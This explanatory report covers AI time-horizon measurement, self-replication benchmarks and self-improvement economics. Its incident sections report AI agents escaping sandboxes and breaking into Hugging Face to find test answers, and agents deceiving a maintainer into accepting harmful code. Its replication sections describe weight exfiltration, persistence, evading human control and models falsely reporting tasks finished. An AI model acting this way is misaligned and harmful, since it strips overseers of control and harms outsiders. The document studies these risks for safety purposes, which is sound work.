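A doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, while elsewhere the assumption holds fairly well. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up in those years may come from how progress is measured.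 The growth since March 2025 is entirely above that range and needs another explanation.

### What a 27-hour horizon means in practice

A 50% success rate is low for most jobs. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though both had been doubling at nearly the same rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour, and the gap between its two horizons was closer to tenfold. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would need to be very short.

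Someone who can easily check the answers might not mind a 50% success rate, since they could run the agent several times and keep an attempt that works. But attempts at the same task aren't independent, so four attempts will include a success less often than the 94% expected from four coin tosses. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, around GPT-5's horizon on the original tasks, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would not help with the third it always failed.

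METR's human testers were also new to the project and got the same instructions as the agents, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make a few real repairs to METR's own software. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 27 hours would take a maintainer 1.5 to 5.4 hours. The gap is probably smaller on long tasks, because a contractor only has to learn the software once.

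Nearly all the tasks involve software and can be marked by a computer, so they may not represent other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured time horizons on other benchmarks, including ones for self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI can quickly do some things that would take people extremely long, but struggles with some simple spatial reasoning.

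Easy marking also makes a skill easy to train, because developers can automatically reward a model for a program that runs or a proof that passes a check. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR's November update tested some of that work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report progress on such hard-to-score tasks, but the 27-hour figure does not apply to them.

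Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as an environment that changes while the agent works. Even within software, agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved just as fast on both.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the harshest criticism of the time horizon, compares it with data OpenAI and Google released on how AI performs on actual work tasks inside the companies. Comparing like models, Naam calculated that 80% horizons projected from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the projected 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, against roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

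Part of that gap comes from the projection. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, and his 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is almost exactly the 50% horizon that METR measured nearly three months later. If the 80% horizon is between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, it is about 3 to 7 hours. That is still more than ten times the companies' figures, which supports his main point that the horizon on tidy tasks greatly overstates how long AI can work dependably in a real organisation. His claim that progress in real work is also much slower than the chart implies is much less certain, because it rests on a few months of data, from June to October 2026.

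The time horizon is good for detecting changes in how fast AI is improving at software work, and most of its known flaws matter less for this purpose. It is a poor guide to when AI will take over a particular job. It indicates how complicated a scheme an AI agent could probably complete against people's wishes, but not whether the agent would start one.

### Actions that nobody authorised

While measuring what AI agents can do, METR also observes how they tend to behave. Its reviewers search the agents' runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and re-score the runs where they find it. In July 2026, agents did something similar outside the test, harming people who had no connection to it.

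The larger case began during internal cybersecurity testing at OpenAI, when AI agents got out of their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to their test. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion carried out from start to finish by an autonomous AI agent system. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no evidence of tampering with public models.

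*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarises the findings of an investigation by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a shared message board to try to cheat, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI missed several chances to notice, beginning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that the company failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

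OpenAI at first treated the episode as a security problem. It later concluded, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that the cause was models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning strategies that conflicted with what their developers wanted. The company says that an internal research model was the main driver and that the case is the most severe of its kind it has found. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, agents were riskiest inside the company, where those safeguards were absent.

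The other case came to light on 28 July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the open internet. The most serious was an attempt to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused it, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

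AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so no agent broke out of its sandbox this time. It had also switched off some of the developers' safeguards to see the most that the models could do, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution. That cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' models, but AISI is not a developer, and it discusses its own mistakes at length in its account.

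In both investigations, the agents pursued goals that people had set, but took forbidden or unforeseen routes to them. This is a weaker form of self-direction than many people fear, but it could become more common as developers assign harder tasks, because difficulty seems to be one of its causes. It also isn't clear what the agents' behaviour in a test implies about ordinary use. AISI could not establish when, or whether, its agents were treating the internet as real rather than as part of a fictional exercise.

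### Whether incidents can be counted

It is tempting to count such incidents each year and read the total as a measure of how prone AI is to misbehave. But the number of incidents on record depends on three things:

recorded incidents = number of runs × chance of misbehaviour per run × chance of detection

Suppose that in one year developers run 10,000 agents, one in 1,000 misbehaves, and monitoring catches 20% of the cases. The record will contain 2 incidents. The next year they run 40,000 agents on newer models, one in 2,000 misbehaves, and monitoring catches 60% of the cases. The record will then contain 12 incidents, six times as many, even though the rate of misbehavior has halved.

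Both of the other factors are changing. OpenAI overlooked its first warnings for weeks, and in AISI's case the misbehaviour started on 25 July, three days before a general security alert exposed it. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it missed, so the count for earlier years may also rise. The number of runs is even harder to determine, because companies do not routinely publish how many agents they run internally or with what permissions.

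These cases also have no natural unit to count. AISI's could be counted as one evaluation, 10 runs or 19 actions, and the Hugging Face attack (the OpenAI case) as one incident or 700 agents. A database that recorded each case as a single entry would leave out most of what happened, while one that counted agents would make the attack look seventy times as important as AISI's case.

A rate measured with the same tasks, permissions and monitoring for each new model would be more useful. AISI's exercise comes close to this. Its figures imply that Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did not misbehave in 44 runs between them, though even a true rate of 5% would produce that result about one time in ten. The comparison between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is also less reliable than it looks, because one agent left behind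 accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Nine runs that influence one another provide less evidence than nine independent runs. The same problem applies, on a much larger scale, to OpenAI's 700 agents.

For now, incidents are better evidence of what is possible than of how often it happens. One confirmed case is enough to show that agents will deceive strangers to pass a test, and the delay before anyone notices is a useful measure of how good the monitoring is. AISI's figures will be hard to compare over time because it is restricting its agents' internet access and adding live monitoring. Its next count would differ from July's even if the models behaved the same way.

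## Measuring whether an AI system can copy itself

People can stop an AI agent by switching off the computers it runs on, unless it has already set up a working copy of itself on a computer they can't find or reach. Many researchers therefore treat self-replication as a warning sign, and several groups have reported that AI systems can already do it. What those reports mean depends on what counts as a copy and how much help the system had.

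### What counts as a copy

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication by four conditions. The AI system must make the copy without human help, and the copy must be running, do everything the original does, and be separate, so that it keeps working if someone shuts the original down. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists what the system must reproduce on another machine: its weights, the application code that makes the model an agent, and the software environment in which both run.

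Some cases come close to meeting this definition. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model cannot normally read its own weights. However, an agent with access to the right computer can copy the file that holds them. Copying the file does not start a new running system, so it is only one step of self-replication.

An agent could also pay for a second instance of itself. Suppose an agent running on Claude opens an account with Anthropic and starts another agent on the same model. The second agent is running and has the same abilities, but Anthropic could stop both by switching off its servers, so the copy isn't separate. For this reason, Pan and colleagues mainly chose open-weight models to test.

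Early tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI systems to install Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, which takes much the same skill as installing a copy of themselves. But the installed model may be too weak to repeat the process, in which case replication ends after one step.

The ability to survive removal, which researchers call persistence, is separate from the ability to copy itself. A system has still copied itself if someone deletes the copy after an hour. A system can also persist without copying itself, as one of Pan and colleagues' agents did when it arranged for its program to restart whenever the researchers stopped it.

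Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) use a looser definition in *SOCK*, a benchmark for self-replication. They grade replication and persistence on separate scales from 0 to 5, and copying a file within one folder earns level 0 for replication. Eight models each attempted five tasks, and 26 of the 40 attempts passed. None of those passes would meet Pan and colleagues' standard, because the tasks involve copying the agent's program and not the model's weights. The overall score is also hard to interpret because it rewards speed and economy. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last despite passing all five tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first after passing two.

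### Why self-replication became a red line

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed five red lines that AI should not cross. The first, in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), rules out systems that can copy or improve themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic. Later that year, ministers at the AI summit in Seoul named unapproved replication among the capabilities that could pose severe risks. The World Economic Forum (2025) used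 it as an example of a behavioural red line.

Pan and colleagues collect the main reasons for measuring self-replication. METR argued that the harm from an AI system with the wrong goals is limited as long as people can easily catch it and shut it down, and that replication removes this limit. Russell added that self-replication is relatively easy to define and check for, at least in simple cases.

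The proposals differ in what they forbid, however. The Beijing statement covers what a system is able to do, while Russell wanted to forbid even failed attempts, because an attempt reveals an unacceptable intention. An experimenter can show that a system has crossed the Beijing statement's line by telling it to copy itself, but the system crosses Russell's only if it tries without being told. The Beijing statement also covers the creation of new systems of "similar or greater abilities", so installing a different model would count if that model were capable enough.

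### Testing the parts

The most detailed test of the separate skills is the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, which the British institute released in 2025. Its designers worked backwards from a system replicating on the open internet and asked what it would need to do. They arrived at four domains:

- obtaining its own weights from the place where its developer keeps them
- obtaining money or computing power
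- installing itself on new computers
- keeping its access to those computers and staying out of human control

They then divided these domains into 20 task families containing 86 tasks. One family tests whether an agent can open an account with a cloud provider, another whether it can pass financial firms' identity checks, and another whether it can create a copy of itself that can also copy itself.

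If every part is necessary, the chance of completing the whole process cannot be higher than the chance of completing the hardest part:

P(whole) ≤ the smallest of P(part 1), P(part 2), …

A system that always fails one necessary part therefore cannot replicate, however well it does on the others. A developer can use such a failure to argue that a model is safe because it cannot do harm. But the argument covers only the routes to replication that the test's designers thought of. A system that runs on hijacked computers doesn't need a bank account, and an open-weight model doesn't need to steal its weights. The failure must also come from a lack of ability. The institute saw some models report tasks as finished without having done anything, and others refuse to continue after identifying the environment as a simulation.

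Passing every part proves much less, because the parts have to succeed one after another. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the best score in each domain as of the third quarter of 2025: 80% for obtaining weights, 84% for obtaining computing power, 46% for installing a copy and 70% for keeping access. If each score were the chance of getting through that stage, and the stages were independent, the chance of getting through all four would be

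0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70 ≈ 0.22

Even 22% is probably too high for real conditions. The tasks are simplified, the four scores may come from different models, and a real system would also have to avoid detection throughout.

The scoring can also overstate the models' abilities. In the first round of tests, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time meets that standard. All the models failed the identity check, and they struggled to set up lasting installations and to get past realistic protections on the weights.

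It is clearer that models are improving than how close they are to being able to replicate. On 11 of the 20 task families, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute still thought models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to.

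### Testing the whole

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested the whole process. They gave 32 AI systems ten trials each, telling them to replicate and providing credentials for a second machine, but not explaining how to proceed. A trial counted as a success if the copy was running and answered a greeting. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the two best each succeeded in seven trials. Even a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in three. Some of the other 21 systems may also be able to replicate, since a system that succeeds 20% of the time would fail all ten trials about one time in nine.

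Pan and colleagues concluded that AI had already crossed the red line of self-replication, a claim the Fudan group first made in the title of *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). This seemed to contradict results from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose stronger models had failed tests of individual steps in self-replication. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' tests did not bring out the models' full abilities, and they published their own agent software so that others could check.

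Another explanation is that the researchers' full replication task was easier than the companies' tests of individual steps. The weights were in a folder that the agent could read, the second machine was available on request, and nobody tried to remove the copy. The experiment mainly tests one of RepliBench's four domains, installing a copy. It shows that open-weight models can do this step, which many people had doubted. Whether that crosses the Beijing line depends on the interpretation of "approval and assistance", because the researchers had approved the copying and supplied the machine.

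*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, removed some of that help by requiring agents to break into the second machine before they could install anything on it. The study became known for one comparison, in which success rose from 6% to 81% in a year. The full results show what each model installed.

| Model | Weights it installed | Successes, out of runs without a refusal | Share of all runs refused |
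|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 (0%) | 4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 10% |
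| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 47 (0%) | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 85 (0%) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 56% |

The rise from 6% to 81% comes entirely from runs in which Claude models installed Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. None of these runs produced a copy of Claude, because Claude's weights were on Anthropic's servers, where the agent couldn't reach them. By Pan and colleagues' definition, the highest success rate for self-replication in the study is 33%. The Beijing statement's wider wording also covers systems of similar ability, but on this evidence Qwen3.5-122B isn't one, since it scored 19% on the task where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81%.

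There is much less evidence of a rise among the models that copied themselves. The fairest comparison is between Qwen3.5-35B, which had no successes, and its successor of the same size, which had four. If the two models were equally good, the newer one would get all four successes by chance about 9% of the time. Air and colleagues also say that Qwen3.6-27B matches GPT-5.4, since both reached 33%. But the Qwen model had a smaller set of weights to move and could hand the installation to a second agent, so the equal scores are weak evidence of equal skill.

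Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target machine in all 36 of its runs, but got the weights onto it in only 8 and a working model in 2. Claude Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs, moved the weights in all 35 and finished with a working model in 29. Breaking in was already easy for Claude in 2025, at least on these targets, but Claude became better at getting a large model running on an unfamiliar machine. To copy itself, an agent that had its own weights would need the same ability.

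Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring capability, but it raises success rates. GPT-5.4's rate falls from 33% to 15% when its refusals count as failures. Refusals offer little protection in open-weight models, because anyone can train them away.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes after a single instruction. In repeated trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first step, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. Each step had a different target, so the rate may have fallen because the targets were harder, not because the copies were weaker.

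Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes another test, which appeared in the summer of 2026. Researchers at Toronto, Cambridge and two other institutions built a prototype computer worm that runs an open-weight model from 2025 on the machines it infects. The worm found about 80% of the weaknesses in its test network, exploited about 53% of those it found, and copied itself in 88% of the cases where it exploited one, or for about 37% of all the weaknesses. The 88% is not comparable with Palisade's figures because the researchers gave the worm ready-made tools for copying itself.

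### Weak targets and explicit instructions

The main objection to these experiments is that the test machines were weakly defended and the agents were told to replicate. Both points are true. Each of Palisade's targets had one simple, deliberate flaw and lacked the monitoring a company would normally have, and the agents were told which machine to attack. Outside experts made similar points in Live Science's article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, and said that criminals using such agents were a bigger concern than AI acting on its own.

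Weak targets inflate the success rate, but a replicator can spread even if most of its attempts fail. What matters is how many new copies each copy makes before someone removes it:

new copies per copy = attempts before removal × success rate per attempt

The population grows if this number is above 1. At a success rate of 33%, a copy needs just over three attempts on average to replicate once. Suppose that only one machine in a hundred is as weak as Palisade's and the rest cannot be broken into. The copy then needs about 300 attempts. Air and colleagues report that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so if failures take as long as successes, 300 attempts would take 6 to 13 days. They also cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion. With these assumed odds, the population could grow or die out. At a success rate of 6%, it would probably die out.

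The calculation also assumes enough suitable machines. An agent would have to find servers that were reachable, vulnerable and equipped with powerful chips, and Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Palisade's public simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the simulator produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours for Claude Opus, which Palisade presents as an upper limit. The figure calls for caution even as an upper limit, because Claude installed Qwen models, which replicate less reliably than Claude does.

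Strong defences might not stop the newest agents. Some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, although they were looking for test answers rather than somewhere to install a copy. Once an agent controls a machine, installing a large model there takes similar work however hard the machine was to break into. Palisade's results for installing a model are therefore more likely to carry over to real conditions than its results for breaking in.

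The objection about instructions holds for propensity, but the experiments are still relevant because a criminal could give the same instruction.

Researchers have also studied whether models tend to copy themselves, mostly in situations designed to provoke copying. Pan and colleagues told one agent to keep its system running during an upgrade, and let it read a file saying that the old version would be shut down because of the risk of self-replication. The agent copied itself to another machine without being told to replicate, but the instruction and the file made copying an obvious idea. Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, after training on documents about a coming attempt to make it comply with harmful requests, tried to take its own weights in 35%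 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. These results suggest that some goals and circumstances can lead a model to copy itself, but they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

For closed models, the largest gap in the evidence is whether they could obtain their own weights. The strongest systems would have to take very large files from a company that guards them, then find enough hardware to run them. None of the end-to-end tests includes taking guarded weights. The open-weight models that have copied themselves didn't need to do this, because anyone can download their weights. In some of Palisade's runs, the agents downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine.

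Smaller models could also remove the need for powerful servers. In October 2026, Anthropic published experiments in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models replicated from start to finish. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests were simplified and omitted some security steps. Anthropic also said that small models might be months away from replicating on household devices. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* gives smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes as examples. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a replicator would be "challenging to shut down".

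That is a forecast, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Ordinary malicious programs have long spread by themselves. A language model can add the ability to choose a different attack for each machine, but a model small enough to run on a TV box would have less of that ability than the models in Palisade's tests. Spreading would not make the model more capable, since each copy would be identical to the original.

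## What self-improvement means and how its effect is calculated

Self-improvement, unlike self-replication, would produce a better AI system. People use the term for anything from an assistant that completes a programmer's lines of code to a system that designs its successor without human help, and evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

### Five meanings

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because its definitions conflict. In a note for METR, two of them explain that everyone uses the term for some kind of feedback in which what models can do affects how fast models improve. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any such feedback, and by that definition recursive self-improvement has been going on for years. Others reserve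 it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development that runs without people.

It helps to separate five things, all of which could happen at the same company.

| Meaning | Example | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps researchers | Programmers accept an AI's suggestions as they type and finish their code 30% sooner | People still plan, run and judge every experiment |
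| AI does whole research tasks | An agent works overnight and returns a training program that runs 3% faster | Overall progress may not change, because the company lacks the chips to test more ideas |
| Overall progress speeds up | Models improve twice as fast as they did two years ago | The pace may stay at double or fall back, because further gains are harder to find |
| Each gain speeds up the next | Equal improvements take 12 months, then 9, then 7, with no extra staff or chips | People may still set the goals and approve every design |
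| A system designs its successor alone | No one at the company does any research | Each successor may be a smaller improvement than the one before |

The five don't form a sequence. Overall progress can double because a company bought more chips, without any help from AI. A system could also design its successor on its own without setting off a loop. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that this doesn't follow, because improvements may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

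They call the loop self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. They define an intelligence explosion more strictly, as capability that reaches infinity in a finite time. They also distinguish AI that could do the research as well and as cheaply as people from AI that actually does it, since regulation or slow adoption could keep people in those jobs.

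Researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's effective output, has a similar problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists four things that "4x" could mean:

- AI is as useful as having everyone do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many employees.
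- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- AI does some large share of the work, such as writing most of the code.

Quadrupling the number of employees helps much less than making each one four times as fast, because people have to coordinate. The third meaning can be misleading too. If someone asked an AI last week for twenty charts they would never have drawn by hand, redoing the week's work without AI would take them far longer, but they would lose little by skipping the charts. The calculations below use the first meaning.

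### From lines of code to research output

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a METR researcher and the first author of the original time-horizon study, worked out in July 2026 what this would imply for researcher uplift. He started with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

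research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If that share is half, code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, then

uplift = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The result is well below 8 because researchers still think, write and plan at their old speed. It is above 2 because the formula lets extra code partly replace other work. For example, a researcher might run ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

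How easily code can replace other work, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, is hard to observe, so Kwa repeated the calculation with a more general formula in which it can vary. At zero, the two kinds of work are needed in fixed proportions, so extra code alone is useless. The higher the value, the more easily one can replace the other.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
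|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the formula above) | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with how easily code can replace other work (the elasticity of substitution). If code is a poor replacement, researchers shift time away from coding, so AI must have made them far faster at it for them to produce eight times as much code. The shift also leaves them much more time for other work. If code is a good replacement, researchers spend more of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour explains the same eightfold rise. The two effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), which is close to the eightfold rise assumed here. The elasticity can't be zero, because researchers who had spent half their time coding could then never use more than twice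 as much code.

The estimate is much more sensitive to β. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median answer among people he asked, and he acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it. The uplift would be 1.9 with 30% and 4.3 with 70%.

The calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, which is probably false. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval). Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, a factor within that range, reduces it to 4.4, and the simple formula then gives an uplift of 2.1.

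AI probably also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa modelled this by assuming that the speed-up on important code is the cube root of the speed-up on unimportant code, so a 27-fold speed-up on unimportant code would mean a threefold speed-up on important code. The uplift then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, or to between 1.84 and 2.08 if the code is also 1.83 times as wordy.

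Finally, the calculation assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research, but they may write extra code because coding has become fun. His colleague Nate Rush suspects that, after allowing for wordy and nearly worthless code, the true increase is closer to 2.5 times, which would make the uplift about 1.6.

If AI also makes researchers 1.3 times as fast at everything other than coding, the uplift instead rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5 from coding agents alone. His calculation is good evidence that the uplift was well above 1 by mid-2026, but whether it was above 2 depends on the quality of code that outsiders can't inspect.

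### From faster progress back to researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the opposite direction. She starts from the finding in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and asks how much faster its researchers must be working if AI is the cause. Her argument has three steps.

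The first step separates better software from more chips. A compute multiplier is an improvement in methods that gives the same result as multiplying the compute by some factor. A model's capability depends on

effective compute = compute multipliers × training compute

so the growth rates of the two parts add up. Suppose that compute multipliers normally account for a share s of the growth, and training compute keeps growing at its usual rate. For overall progress to double, compute multipliers must grow x times as fast, where

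s·x + (1 − s) = 2, so x = 1 + 1/s

If software normally accounts for two-thirds of progress, x is 2.5, and if it accounts for half, x is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI instead of a doubling, which would lower x from 2.5 to about 2. The weakest assumption in this step is that training compute didn't also grow faster than usual.

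The second step goes from compute multipliers to labour. Researchers have to test their ideas, which takes chips as well as people. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

pace of software progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute follows its previous trend, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. Doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

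The exponent is largely a guess. Redwood Research prefers 0.55 for labour but considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The labour needed varies greatly over that range.

| Exponent on labour | Labour needed for 2× software progress | For 2.5× | For 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10× | 21× | 39× |
| 0.5 | 4× | 6.3× | 9× |
| 0.55 | 3.5× | 5.3× | 7.4× |
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 3.7× | 4.8× |

The assumption about experiment compute is even weaker. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more chips, because untested ideas have little value. If labour and experiment compute both rise by a factor of 2.5, software progress speeds up by the same factor, with no squaring. He estimates that AI then accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

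The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need increasing uplift to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the required uplift may be about 10 after several months at that pace, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

The uplift could be much higher on her own assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software efficiency and the effort spent on improving it have both been tripling each year. If effort must triple each year to keep progress steady, it has to rise in proportion to efficiency. Six months at 2.5 times the usual pace would leave software efficiency 3^0.75, or about 2.3, times as high as it would otherwise have been. Research effort would also have to be 2.3 times as high, and since labour is only half of effort in this model, labour would have to rise by a factor of 2.3², or about 5.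 Multiplying this by the 6.3 from the second step gives an uplift of more than 30. This figure is hard to believe, which suggests that an earlier assumption is wrong. The most likely explanation is extra compute for experiments.

These formulas also show what Kwa's estimate implies for overall progress. With an exponent of 0.5, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up software progress by 1.68, and if software accounts for two-thirds of progress, overall progress speeds up by

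(2/3 × 1.68) + 1/3 ≈ 1.45

This is well short of a doubling. Kwa's code figure is from spring 2026 and METR's assessment is from the autumn, so both could be right if uplift grew quickly in between.

People who agree on the uplift can also disagree about how close it is to doubling progress, because they define progress differently. Kwa counts only the pace of research and puts the uplift needed at 3.5, while Redwood Research also counts the contribution of training compute and puts it at 5.3.

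### When the loop sustains itself

In a self-improvement loop, each improvement in AI must speed up work on the next one by more than enough to offset its added difficulty, so a one-time uplift, however large, does not create a loop.

The simplest case is a company where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. Everything then depends on whether doubling research effort yields more or less than a doubling of software efficiency. Call the number of doublings it yields r. To keep progress steady, effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) with each doubling of efficiency, but the effort available grows by a factor of 2. So

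time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and r is 1.5. The second needs 1.59 times the effort, but twice as much is available, so it takes 9.5 months. The third takes 7.6 months and the fourth takes 6. If r is 0.75 instead, each doubling needs 2.52 times the effort of the last, so the doublings take 12, 15, 19 and 24 months. Progress slows even though AI does all the work. At exactly r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

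Taken literally, the first case implies infinitely many doublings in less than five years. No physical process can do that, so r would have to fall at some point.

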